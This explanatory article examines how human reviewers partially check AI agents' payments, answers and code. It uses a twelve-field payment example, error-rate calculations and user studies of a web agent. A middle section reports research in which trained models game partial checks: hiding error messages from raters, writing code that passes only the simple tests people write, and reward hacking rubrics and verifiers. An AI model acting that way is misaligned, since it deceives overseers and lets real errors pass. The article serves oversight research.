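# Partial checking of AI agents' work by human reviewers, and the errors it misses

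## What a reviewer of an agent's work is asked to approve

Partial verification means that a person approves a whole piece of work after checking only some of its parts against the instructions or a source. People have long done this with invoices, contracts and order forms. It matters more now that AI agents hand over finished payments, bookings, commands and code changes, often more than anyone can read through.

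Definitions of an AI agent vary, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it with some independence and acts on goals a user has given it. An ordinary chatbot gives one reply to each query, while an agent can work through many steps on its own, such as opening web pages, running code, filling in forms and, where the user has stored card details, paying. Wang and colleagues point out that the way people deploy an agent determines how much it completes before a person is involved again. At one extreme the person approves every step, and at the other they see only the finished result. The same model doing the same task can therefore give its user very different things to review, four of which are common.

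A permission prompt lets a person allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. Magentic-UI, a research interface for agents that operate a web browser, stops for approval before any irreversible action. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a user who buys museum tickets through it and must approve the payment. If the agent has picked the wrong day, or a day when the museum is closed, the prompt helps only if the user notices the mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention.

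Often the agent stops later, after it has filled in a form or set up a transaction, such as a full shopping cart, a booking, or a bank transfer that needs only a click. The reviewer sees the values the agent has chosen, but usually not where each one came from.

When the task is a question, the user gets a final answer and a trace, which is the record of steps, explanations and screenshots that an agent shows for its work. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers went through 96 recorded runs of web agents by hand and marked each step that someone would need to trace or verify the result. The average run took 12.26 steps over 5.18 web pages, and only 3.09 of those steps, about a quarter, counted as evidence. The rest were homepages loading, abandoned searches and failed clicks. The reader of a trace has to find the steps that matter, because nobody has marked them. The runs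 came from o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced, so the exact figures have probably changed.

Programmers get a diff, which shows the lines that a code change adds and removes. One of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said he opens the diff, goes through it file by file for a general impression, and then turns to the areas that look most important. If he asks the agent for a correction, he has to review again, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code while making it.

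### A payment with twelve fields

In one hypothetical case, a company's agent reads an invoice from a supplier, Northgate Packaging, and prepares a payment that an employee has to approve.

| Field | Value the agent entered | What the reviewer could compare it with | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Northgate Packaging Ltd | Invoice, supplier register | Yes |
| Account number | Ends in 7726 | Supplier register | No |
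| Bank code | Ends in 11 | Supplier register | No |
| Amount | 4,860.00 | Invoice | Yes |
| Currency | Euro | Invoice | No |
| Payment date | 30 October | Payment terms on the invoice | Yes |
| Invoice reference | NP-2093 | Invoice | No |
| Purchase order | 5517 | Purchasing records | No |
| Tax code | Standard rate | Invoice, tax rules | No |
| Cost centre | Warehouse | Company's account list | No |
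| Transfer type | Standard | Payment policy | No |
| Bank charges | Shared | Contract with the supplier | No |

Each row is a field, meaning one part of an output that can be checked separately. The employee compares the payee, amount and date with the invoice, finds that they match, and approves. This is partial verification, whereas full-field verification would mean comparing all twelve fields before approving. Other kinds of work have fields too, such as the target of a command, a changed line in a diff, or an assumption behind an answer.

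Payee, amount and date are salient fields. A salient field attracts the reviewer's attention because of its position, size, familiarity, highlighting or ease of checking, and these three are familiar and easy to see on the invoice. The account number is harder to check because the employee has to look up a string of digits in another system.

Coverage is the share of an output's fields that the reviewer checks, here 3 of 12, or 25%. A weakness of this measure is that it counts every field equally, so two reviewers with 25% coverage may run very different risks depending on which fields they check. A wrong cost centre means a correction in the books, but a wrong account number can send the whole sum to a stranger.

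A reviewer can check a wrong field and still miss the error. The detection rate is the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong field notices the error. Suppose the total on the invoice is 4,680 and the agent has swapped two digits. If nine in ten employees who compare the two numbers would catch the swap, the detection rate for it is 90%. An error still present after approval is a residual error. It remains either because nobody checked the field or because the person who checked it missed the error. A higher detection rate helps only in the second case, so it would not help catch a wrong account number that nobody compared. Full-field verification still leaves some residual errors unless detection is perfect.

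A form's software checks will typically reject an account number with too few digits but accept a real one that belongs to the wrong company, because its format is correct. An error that triggers no warning and passes the checks supplied with the output is a silent defect. The human reviewer may be the only remaining safeguard against such errors.

### Three ways to miss an error

Suppose the account number was wrong and the money has been sent. The payment log shows one approval, with a name and a time, but not why the employee missed the mistake.

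The screen may never have shown the number. A prompt that reads "Pay Northgate Packaging €4,860 on 30 October?" leaves out eight of the twelve fields, and a reviewer who overlooks the euro sign misses a ninth. Reading the prompt more carefully won't recover the missing fields. Links to sources can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that sorts search results by price and filters them by location. A user who follows the link afterwards may find the page without either setting, and would have to redo the search to see what the agent saw.

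It is also possible that the number was there but the employee missed it by looking straight from the payee to the amount.

The employee may instead have read the number and judged it to be right. People overlook swapped digits, and they accept values that they lack the knowledge to question, as many would with a tax code. They can also use the wrong reference. If the agent copied the account number from a forged invoice, an employee who compares the form with that invoice will find a match. Evidence that someone looked at a field is therefore only weak evidence that they assessed it. Managers of industrial plants had operators log instrument readings by hand to keep them attentive, but, as Bainbridge (1983) remarked in *Ironies of Automation*, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

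These failures need different fixes. Adding the account number to the prompt helps only if it was missing. If reviewers skip a field, they need more time or something that directs them to it. If they misjudge it, the fix is a better source or a better-informed reviewer. In an experiment that records only whether participants caught an error, researchers can't tell which of these failures occurred unless they also tracked what participants opened or looked at.

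### Fields with no place on the screen

Some fields are implicit, meaning that the output depends on them but does not display them. In one task that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave their participants, an agent had to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits a year. The answer is a single sum of money, but it depends on decisions about which age band each child falls into, whether a two-year-old needs a ticket or a pass at all, and which ticket price to use if prices vary. If the agent puts a child in the wrong band, its total can be wrong even though its arithmetic is correct, and a reviewer who checks only the visible arithmetic will miss the error.

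Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list such built-in assumptions among the hard problems of reviewing agents, along with information the agent looked for and did not find, sources it never opened, and decisions that affected the result but seemed too minor to interrupt the user for. Summaries can hide these problems. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the agent reports in its summary that a product meets all the user's requirements, but it had failed to apply the right filters and had missed a qualifying option. The product named in the answer may be real even though the search was flawed.

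Default settings pose a similar problem. If the transfer-type row says "Standard", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent chose that setting or left it as it was. In code, a diff marks deleted lines, but a programmer who only reads the new version of the file or runs the program to see whether it works won't see them. One of those lines may have prevented the company from paying an invoice twice. A diff also doesn't show a line that the agent should have added but didn't.

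The supplier payment also has implicit fields: whether the company has already paid this invoice, whether the goods arrived, and, if Northgate had two invoices open, whether the agent picked the right one. With these three added to the twelve on the form, an employee who checks every row has covered 12 of 15 fields, or 80%. In practice nobody knows the true total, because nobody can be sure that a list of implicit fields is complete. Any coverage figure based on visible fields is therefore best read as an upper limit.

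### Automation bias and complacency

Two concepts from older research help explain why a person might skip a field that an automated system has filled in, or approve it with little scrutiny. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency, in this research, means monitoring the system less closely than the situation requires.

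Both come from work on aviation and process control, where machines had taken over routine operation and people stayed on to supervise. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the automatic system and step in when it failed. People are badly suited to this monitoring. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated observers could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She also expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once the system had run acceptably for a long time.

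Bainbridge's deeper objection was that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, a supervisor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable", which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and they proposed a single model of both, based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An employee who approves payments between phone calls is in roughly that position.

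Mitchell and colleagues apply this research to AI agents. They stress that an overseer may have to review an agent's reasoning, choice of tools, plans and output, all produced faster than anyone can read. They also point to anchoring, people's tendency to agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Most approval screens show the decision first, so the employee sees 4,860 on the form before looking at the invoice.

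Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applies only partly to approval screens. Her operator watched a live process, whereas an employee could in principle spend an hour on a payment form. Her half-hour limit is therefore more relevant to someone watching an agent work, or clearing a long queue of prompts, than to someone reviewing a single form. Her paper also draws on other people's experiments and reports none of its own. The loss of attention after a long run of good work does seem to carry over, as does the habit of checking whether a result looks acceptable when it would be more useful to check whether each part is right.

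### When a partial check is enough

Partial checking can still be reasonable. People hand work to an agent to save effort, and an employee who spends as long checking a payment as it would have taken to prepare saves none. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers and found that they checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Several read the agent's plan or the results of automated tests instead of the code. The researchers regard such shortcuts as a necessary adaptation to more work than anyone could inspect in full, rather than as laziness.

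Mitchell and colleagues are more alarmed by the same habits. They grant that shortcuts are practical, but expect them to lead to poor control over increasingly capable agents. Samir Passi is an author of both papers, and the disagreement between them is smaller than it sounds, because a shortcut can be sensible for the person who takes it and still let errors through.

The risk of partial checking depends on whether errors in the unchecked fields can be caught and corrected later, and on where the agent tends to make mistakes. Skipping the cost centre is probably fine if the accounts department reviews cost centres every month and can move a wrong entry in a minute. Skipping the account number is riskier, because the company may not get the money back. An employee who learned to check amounts because human clerks mistype them may be checking a field that the agent nearly always gets right,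 while the agent's mistakes are in rows that the employee has never had reason to read.

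## Calculation: how much a partial check can catch

If c is the chance that the reviewer checks a given field, and d is the detection rate when the field is checked, the chance of catching an error there is c × d. An employee who looks up the account number on half of all payments, and spots nine in ten wrong numbers when looking, catches 45% of all wrong account numbers.

### The supplier payment in numbers

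Let p be the chance that the agent gets a field wrong. The chance that the field is still wrong after review is

r = p × (1 − c × d)

Suppose also that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a payment with n fields still contains at least one error is then

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

The payment to Northgate Packaging has twelve visible fields. If the agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error without review is 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%. If an employee always checks the payee, amount and date, and catches and corrects 90% of the errors in them, the error rate falls to 0.1% in those three fields and stays at 1% in the other nine. The chance of at least one remaining error is then 1 − 0.999³ × 0.99⁹, or 8.9%.

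| Review | Detection rate | Payments that still contain an error | Errors left per 1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.4% | 120 |
| The same 3 fields | 90% | 8.9% | 93 |
| All 12 fields | 90% | 1.2% | 12 |
| All 12 fields | 70% | 3.5% | 36 |

The 1% and the detection rates are round numbers for illustration. The last row assumes that attention declines over twelve comparisons, and the full check still leaves far fewer errors than a careful check of three fields. Detection across all twelve would have to fall to about 22% before the full check missed as many errors as the partial one. Some reviewers may detect that few, since detection can drop when errors are rare, and a person who ticks twelve boxes without reading the fields detects none.

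Like coverage, these figures treat all fields alike. Weighting errors by their cost means multiplying each field's r by the loss an error there would cause, then adding the results. Suppose a wrong account number loses the company the full €4,860 and any other error costs €20 to correct. Without review, the expected loss is about €50.80 per payment. The three-field habit reduces it to €50.26, while looking up only the account number reduces it to about €7.

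### Random choice against habit

The employee could still check three fields but choose them at random for each payment. Each field then has a 3 in 12 chance of being checked. In general, a reviewer who randomly picks k of n fields checks each one with probability k/n. In the example, nine fields go unchecked whichever three are picked, so on average 8.9% of payments still contain an error.

The benefit of random selection is that it leaves no field permanently unchecked. Under the fixed habit, nine fields have a c of zero however many payments the employee reviews. That matters most for errors that repeat. Suppose the agent has stored a wrong account number for Northgate and uses it on every invoice. Under the fixed habit, the employee never finds it. With random selection and 90% detection, the employee has a 22.5% chance of catching it on each payment, so finding it takes four or five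 payments on average, and there is a 92% chance of finding it within ten.

By then, several payments may have gone to the wrong account. Random selection is good at finding a recurring fault but gives any single payment little protection. If errors in one field account for most of the possible loss, it makes more sense to check that field every time and choose the others at random.

### Where the errors are

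The 8.9% figure assumes that errors are spread evenly across the form. If the average stays at 0.12 errors per payment but all the errors are in the payee, amount and date, at 4% each, the same three checks cut the share of faulty payments from 11.5% to 1.2%. If the errors are all in the other nine fields, at 1.33% each, the share stays at 11.4%, although coverage is still 25%.

Errors can also occur in groups. An agent that opens the wrong invoice will probably get the payee, the amount and the date wrong together, and an employee who spots one of these errors will look at the rest. If the employee detects each error 90% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all three is one in a thousand, though a distracted employee might miss them all. Partial checks work well against this kind of mistake, but they can't catch a group of errors that lies wholly in the unchecked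 fields, such as an old account number and an old bank code taken from the same outdated supplier record.

If errors are independent, an employee who finds the payee, amount and date correct has no reason to be surer of the rest of the form. The chance of an error somewhere in the other nine fields is 8.6% both before and after the check. A correct field is evidence about an unchecked one only to the extent that errors in the two share a cause. If half of all wrong account numbers came from picking the wrong supplier, which also puts the wrong name on the form, then seeing the right name would lower the chance of a wrong account number from 1% to about 0.5%. Even this inference fails with fraud, because someone who forges an invoice to redirect the money has every reason to get the payee, amount and date right.

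A long run of clean results has the same limits. If the employee checks the amounts in 1,000 payments and finds none wrong, the agent probably gets fewer than about 1 in 300 amounts wrong. But these checks set no upper limit on the rate of wrong account numbers, because the employee didn't check those.

### How errors move into unchecked fields

The calculation so far has held the agent's error rates fixed, but in practice people adjust agents in response to what reviewers catch. Suppose the company reports every correction to the agent's developer, who fixes the causes, and the error rates for the payee, amount and date fall from 1% to 0.1%. The agent now makes fewer errors. But even with no deception by anyone, the share of all errors that the employee's three checks catch falls from 22.5% to about 3%, because nearly all the remaining errors are in the other nine fields.

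Economists have studied a related effect in people, using "agent" to mean a person who works on behalf of someone else, the principal. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent who divides effort among several tasks, some easier for the principal to measure than others. In the main version of the model, how burdensome the agent finds the work depends only on total effort, so paying more for results in one task draws effort away from the others. A factory that can count its output but can't easily judge quality may get more goods of lower quality if it pays by the piece. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding any one task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it get harder to measure, and that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some good measures exist. They also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure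 to one person and the rest to another.

The wage model applies to AI only by analogy, because a language model does not ration its effort for pay. The closest equivalent to the wage is the reward in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a language model so that it produces more of what people rate highly.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. In their example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. If no error appears, the assistant may have left the system alone, or it may have failed and hidden the message. If raters assume nothing went wrong, hiding the message earns a better rating than showing it, and training reinforces the hiding. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning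 that the work looks better than it is. They use "overjustification" for an assistant that gives up some real performance to make a good impression, for instance by producing needlessly long logs. They prove that if the same events always look the same to raters, any way of working that gets the best possible ratings without being the best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

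Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the point as an inequality. An inferior way of working can get the highest rating only if raters overrate it, relative to the best one, by at least the difference in quality between the two. The gap closes in the special case where raters know exactly how the assistant behaves and reason perfectly from that, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic. Two papers from 2025 propose more modest repairs. In RLHF, a second model usually learns to imitate the raters, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* suggests giving it only what the raters saw, so that it does not treat their ratings as based on information they lacked. *RLHS* would have people judge outcomes they have already experienced, which are harder to misrepresent than future ones.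 For a payment, that could mean asking for the rating after the supplier has confirmed that the money arrived.

Lang and colleagues modelled raters mathematically, while *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real ones. Its programming experiment comes close to partial verification. In a pilot study, people judging whether a program was correct wrote an average of 2.4 tests for it, all with simple inputs. The researchers therefore trained a model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after it. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs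 and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test a student wrote, whereas earlier ones typically failed the first. When the researchers instead trained on full correctness, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Wen and colleagues reported a similar rise in a reading task, but that half of the paper is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that assigned rewards was not given the stories. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original had shown no gain. They repeated only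 one of the two reading set-ups and did not rerun the human study. In the programming task, they found that the software had truncated about a third of the problems and capped the length of the answers, which may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read. The programming result still stands, though its size is probably exaggerated. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

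Much of the 2026 work replaces the human rater with a program that accepts or rejects answers, so researchers know exactly what goes unchecked. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite sequences of digits according to rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was right only in those two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also audited a random quarter of the accepted answers in full and used the findings to guide training, 95.2% were correct. They had planted the shortcut and shown the model examples of it beforehand, so the experiment shows what a fixed gap in checking can do when conditions favour exploiting it. Commercial agents may behave quite differently.

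The same thing happens with lists of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a medical question-answering model before and after training on such a list. AI judges who scored by the list preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the list preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. A better judge does not fix this if the list stays the same. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), one judge scored everything. The trained model gained five points on the score that published work usually reports but lost 28 points on appropriateness, which the researchers had kept out of training.

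Designers of automatic checks can respond by checking everything. In one task from *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, a program gets credit for an element of a web page only if all of the element's layout values are correct, so a program that always gives the most common value gets no credit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method closer to a random draw of fields, called Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that a model never trains on the same list twice. Neither approach covers criteria that nobody thought to write down.

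Training doesn't always make the problem worse, though. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts, one in which training amplifies errors that a checker accepts, and one in which such errors come from the original model and training is fairly robust to them. The best evidence for the second account comes from Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang trained small models on short programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a set of about 105 per task. A gap in a test suite lets the same wrong program through every time, so the errors don't average out as random noise would. In the main model, about 48% of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. But the untrained models had already been making the same mistakes, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps. On new tasks, the model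 trained on the original tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse than the one trained on the larger set.

Zhang limits the claims to small models, short tasks and 400 steps. At a larger scale, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that reasoning models trained on automatic checks, including GPT-5, were asked to find a general rule but listed the answer to each example instead. GPT-4o did not do this, but it differs from GPT-5 in more than its training method.

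None of this applies to an employee's approvals unless the developer trains on them or the company compares approval rates to choose between agents or instructions. If the agent is fixed and the approvals are only recorded in the payment log, the pattern of errors doesn't change. If the approvals are used for training or selection, errors are most likely to build up in the fields that reviewers regularly skip, though these experiments don't show how quickly that would happen at a company.

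### Measuring what reviewers miss

A company can't find the errors its reviewers missed by studying its approval records, because those records contain only the errors that somebody caught. Moya and colleagues prove the equivalent for training. The record of prompts, answers and passes has the same statistical distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, so distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the record.

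A company can estimate its catch rate with seeded errors, which are known errors placed in the review queue. Suppose it changes the account number on 20 payments, makes sure none of them can reach the bank, and sends them for approval. If employees stop 3, they are catching about 15% of wrong account numbers. That figure is c × d for this field. To separate c from d, the company would need a log of who opened the supplier register. With only 20 seeds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. If the same employees caught 6 real wrong account numbers that month, a rate of 15% would imply about 40 in total, of which 34 went through.

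Seeding errors works only if they are about as hard to spot as real ones. It also makes errors more common than usual, which may sharpen reviewers' attention (some organisations seed errors for that purpose). And a company will seed only the fields it has thought of.

Researchers test both automatic checkers and human raters by altering what they review and seeing how they respond. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, altered correct actions in ways known to either keep them valid or break them, then ran its checker on the results. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) secretly swapped the preferences people had expressed between AI answers to test whether they would notice.

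A full audit of a random sample can estimate the remaining error rate without artificial errors. An auditor picks approved payments at random and compares every field with its source, such as the supplier register for account numbers. If 8.9% of payments still contain an error, a sample of 300 should include about 27 of them. The sample is less informative about any one field. If 1% of account numbers are wrong, there is a 5% chance that a sample of 300 will include none of them, so finding none can't rule out an error rate of nearly 1%. Auditors also miss errors, and if they detect 90% of those in the sample, their count will be about a tenth too low.

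An audit can also show where to look for errors. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. The counts predicted well which tasks would later produce wrongly rewarded programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) repeats the audit every 20 training steps. A stronger AI judge regrades the model's answers, and the researchers count the criteria that the training judge passed but the stronger judge rejects.

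Two reviewers who each miss some errors can still provide an estimate of the total, including the errors they both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, in Denmark, and Lincoln arrived at it independently in 1930 for waterfowl (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*). It works for any search that two people carry out separately.

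Suppose two employees review the same batch of payments without conferring. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 errors on both lists. The second employee found 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If the second employee catches half of all errors, the 10 on that list are half of the total, so the total is about 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

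12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the employees found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, which leaves an estimated 4 that both missed. This calculation requires a record of which errors both employees found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a less precise method for cases where nobody kept one. With small numbers, the standard formulas can be inaccurate even when their assumptions hold, and Webster and Kemp show that widely used versions often underestimate the total.

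The main assumption is that the two employees find errors independently, so an error found by one is as likely as any other to be found by the second. Some errors are easier to see, so both employees tend to find them, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the employees divide the form between them, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

Shared checking habits distort the estimate more. Suppose the batch contained 30 errors, 20 of them in fields that both employees check and 10 in account numbers that neither looks up. The counts could still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate would still be 20, but the employees would have missed 14 errors between them instead of 4. They could not tell this from the three counts. Adding a third employee with the same habits would make the estimate more precise for the fields they all check, but it would still leave out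 the account numbers.

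## Experiments on people reviewing agents' web tasks and commands

Most experiments on people who review agents' work record only whether the reviewer accepted the whole output, so they can't show whether the reviewer skipped a field or misjudged it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closest to distinguishing the two, because their participants explained their decisions. The researchers ran three studies on Magentic-UI, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

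### Pizza, tuna recipes and aquarium tickets

In the first study, participants spent an hour with the live agent and ran three tasks at once, as someone might when leaving an agent to work and checking back later. They asked it to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and calculate the Seattle Aquarium savings described earlier. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the participants and the agent together got the wrong result on 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

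These counts overstate how often reviewers missed something, since some participants noticed a problem and couldn't fix it, but they still give a good idea of which errors reviewers miss. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, but the cart held only two. The participant checked the order against the log and believed it, when a look at the cart would have revealed the mistake. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible. Someone who checked only the recipes on the list could not have discovered which ones were missing.

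An example with invented prices shows how far a hidden assumption can move the total in the aquarium task while leaving it plausible. Suppose the two-year-old gets in free, so four visits take twelve tickets, eight for the adults and four for the five-year-old. If the agent uses a youth ticket price that is $5 too high, it overstates the saving by $20. If local residents pay $2 less per ticket and the agent uses the visitor price, it overstates the saving by $24.

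In six of the twelve attempts, the agent couldn't find a youth price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three arrived at the right answer. This 50% is the closest the study comes to a catch rate for a single field, but with only six cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The study also shows that people can catch an error without correcting it, whereas the calculation above treated the two as one step.

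Participants noticed other assumptions even less often. Only two noticed that the agent had treated the family as living outside Washington State. Magentic-UI prompted one, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to supply them. Three participants noticed that ticket prices also varied by day, but they disagreed on whether to use the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. Since no single answer would have satisfied all three, the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

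Several participants looked at the final answer first and investigated only if it seemed unlikely. This would catch an implausible result, such as a saving of $9,000, but not a plausible-looking one, such as an estimated ticket price. Participants also didn't always check when they were suspicious. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

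### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants had found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries and compared them. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, imagined returning to finished tasks instead of running the agent themselves. They judged whether each answer was right, or could reply that they didn't have enough information. The tasks came from AssistantBench, a set of web questions for testing agents, and the answers came from Magentic-UI running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers made the summaries by hand, imitating what software might later produce.

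The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design gave a short written justification, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer rather than the agent's process, with a tick beside each completed requirement. Below these it listed the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could open the full trace in all three designs.

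| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time on wrong answers | Average time on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s | 8 min 45 s |

The specification did best and took longest, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. The percentages for wrong answers fit 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the flowchart's true rate could be roughly 20% to 60%, and the specification's 45% to 80%. Each design also had its own tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. The scoring favoured the citation design, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct reply for both of its wrong answers, but for only one of the two in each of the other designs.

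Before each review, participants estimated how long they would need to do the task themselves. Their estimates averaged seven to eight minutes, about as long as the reviews took. These figures suggest that checking the agent's work saved little or no time over doing the task, though the review times include thinking aloud and filling in answers, and the estimates are only guesses.

When people accepted a wrong answer, their most common explanation was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One participant wrote that the process looked "quite reasonable" and that they could imagine following a similar one. But sensible steps can still produce a wrong answer. Suppose an agent has to find hiking trails that at least three parents recommend. It opens each trail's page, reads the reviews and counts those from parents. These steps look just as sound if the agent miscounts. A flowchart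 of the steps can show that one is missing, but not that the agent carried one out badly. One participant caught an error by noticing in the flowchart that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children.

The presence of evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the relevant information was visible. Five people did not open all the screenshots behind a claim, and six believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. Another participant objected that an agent's citations push the reader to follow the agent's steps, which makes it hard to judge the answer against sources the agent never opened.

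The specification avoids some of this by directing people to the requirements the answer must meet. But the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even when the agent had failed to meet it. A reviewer who relied on that tick would be checking the agent's work against the agent's own record, like the participant who compared a pizza order with the agent's log.

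Participants liked the specification best on average. However, when asked which display would best help them check an answer, the eight who replied slightly favored the original, long-winded trace over the specification because of the trace's detail.

### A checklist linked to the evidence

For the last study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Each requirement was marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and icons beside it linked to the relevant text and a highlighted screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with one close to the original. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The agent now ran on GPT-5. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the browser freely, so many redid the task themselves.

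| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 3 min 53 s | 3 min 41 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

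Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the percentages, times and confidence scores, and the counts here are calculated from them. The four-point improvement came from participants wrongly rejecting two correct answers with the original interface and none with the new one. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface.

That rate is uncertain and could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. It is probably also higher than people would manage in ordinary use, since several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort for an everyday task.

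The researchers express differences between the interfaces as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. For time, g was −0.29, meaning people were faster on average with the new interface, but the interval ran from −1.95 to 1.26. The saving was larger when people correctly rejected a wrong answer, at 41 seconds on average, but that interval also includes zero (g −0.65, from −1.54 to 0.12).

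The clearest change was in people's confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, which was 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale with the new interface (g 0.85, interval from 0.01 to 1.88). The interval only just excludes zero, and the estimate rests on 11 judgements per interface, some of them probably from the same people. If the effect is real, the new interface removes a useful warning sign. With the original interface, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their hesitation was a reason to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure either way. The researchers suspect that the rows of green ticks made people more confident. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were also often highly confident while missing silent defects in code.

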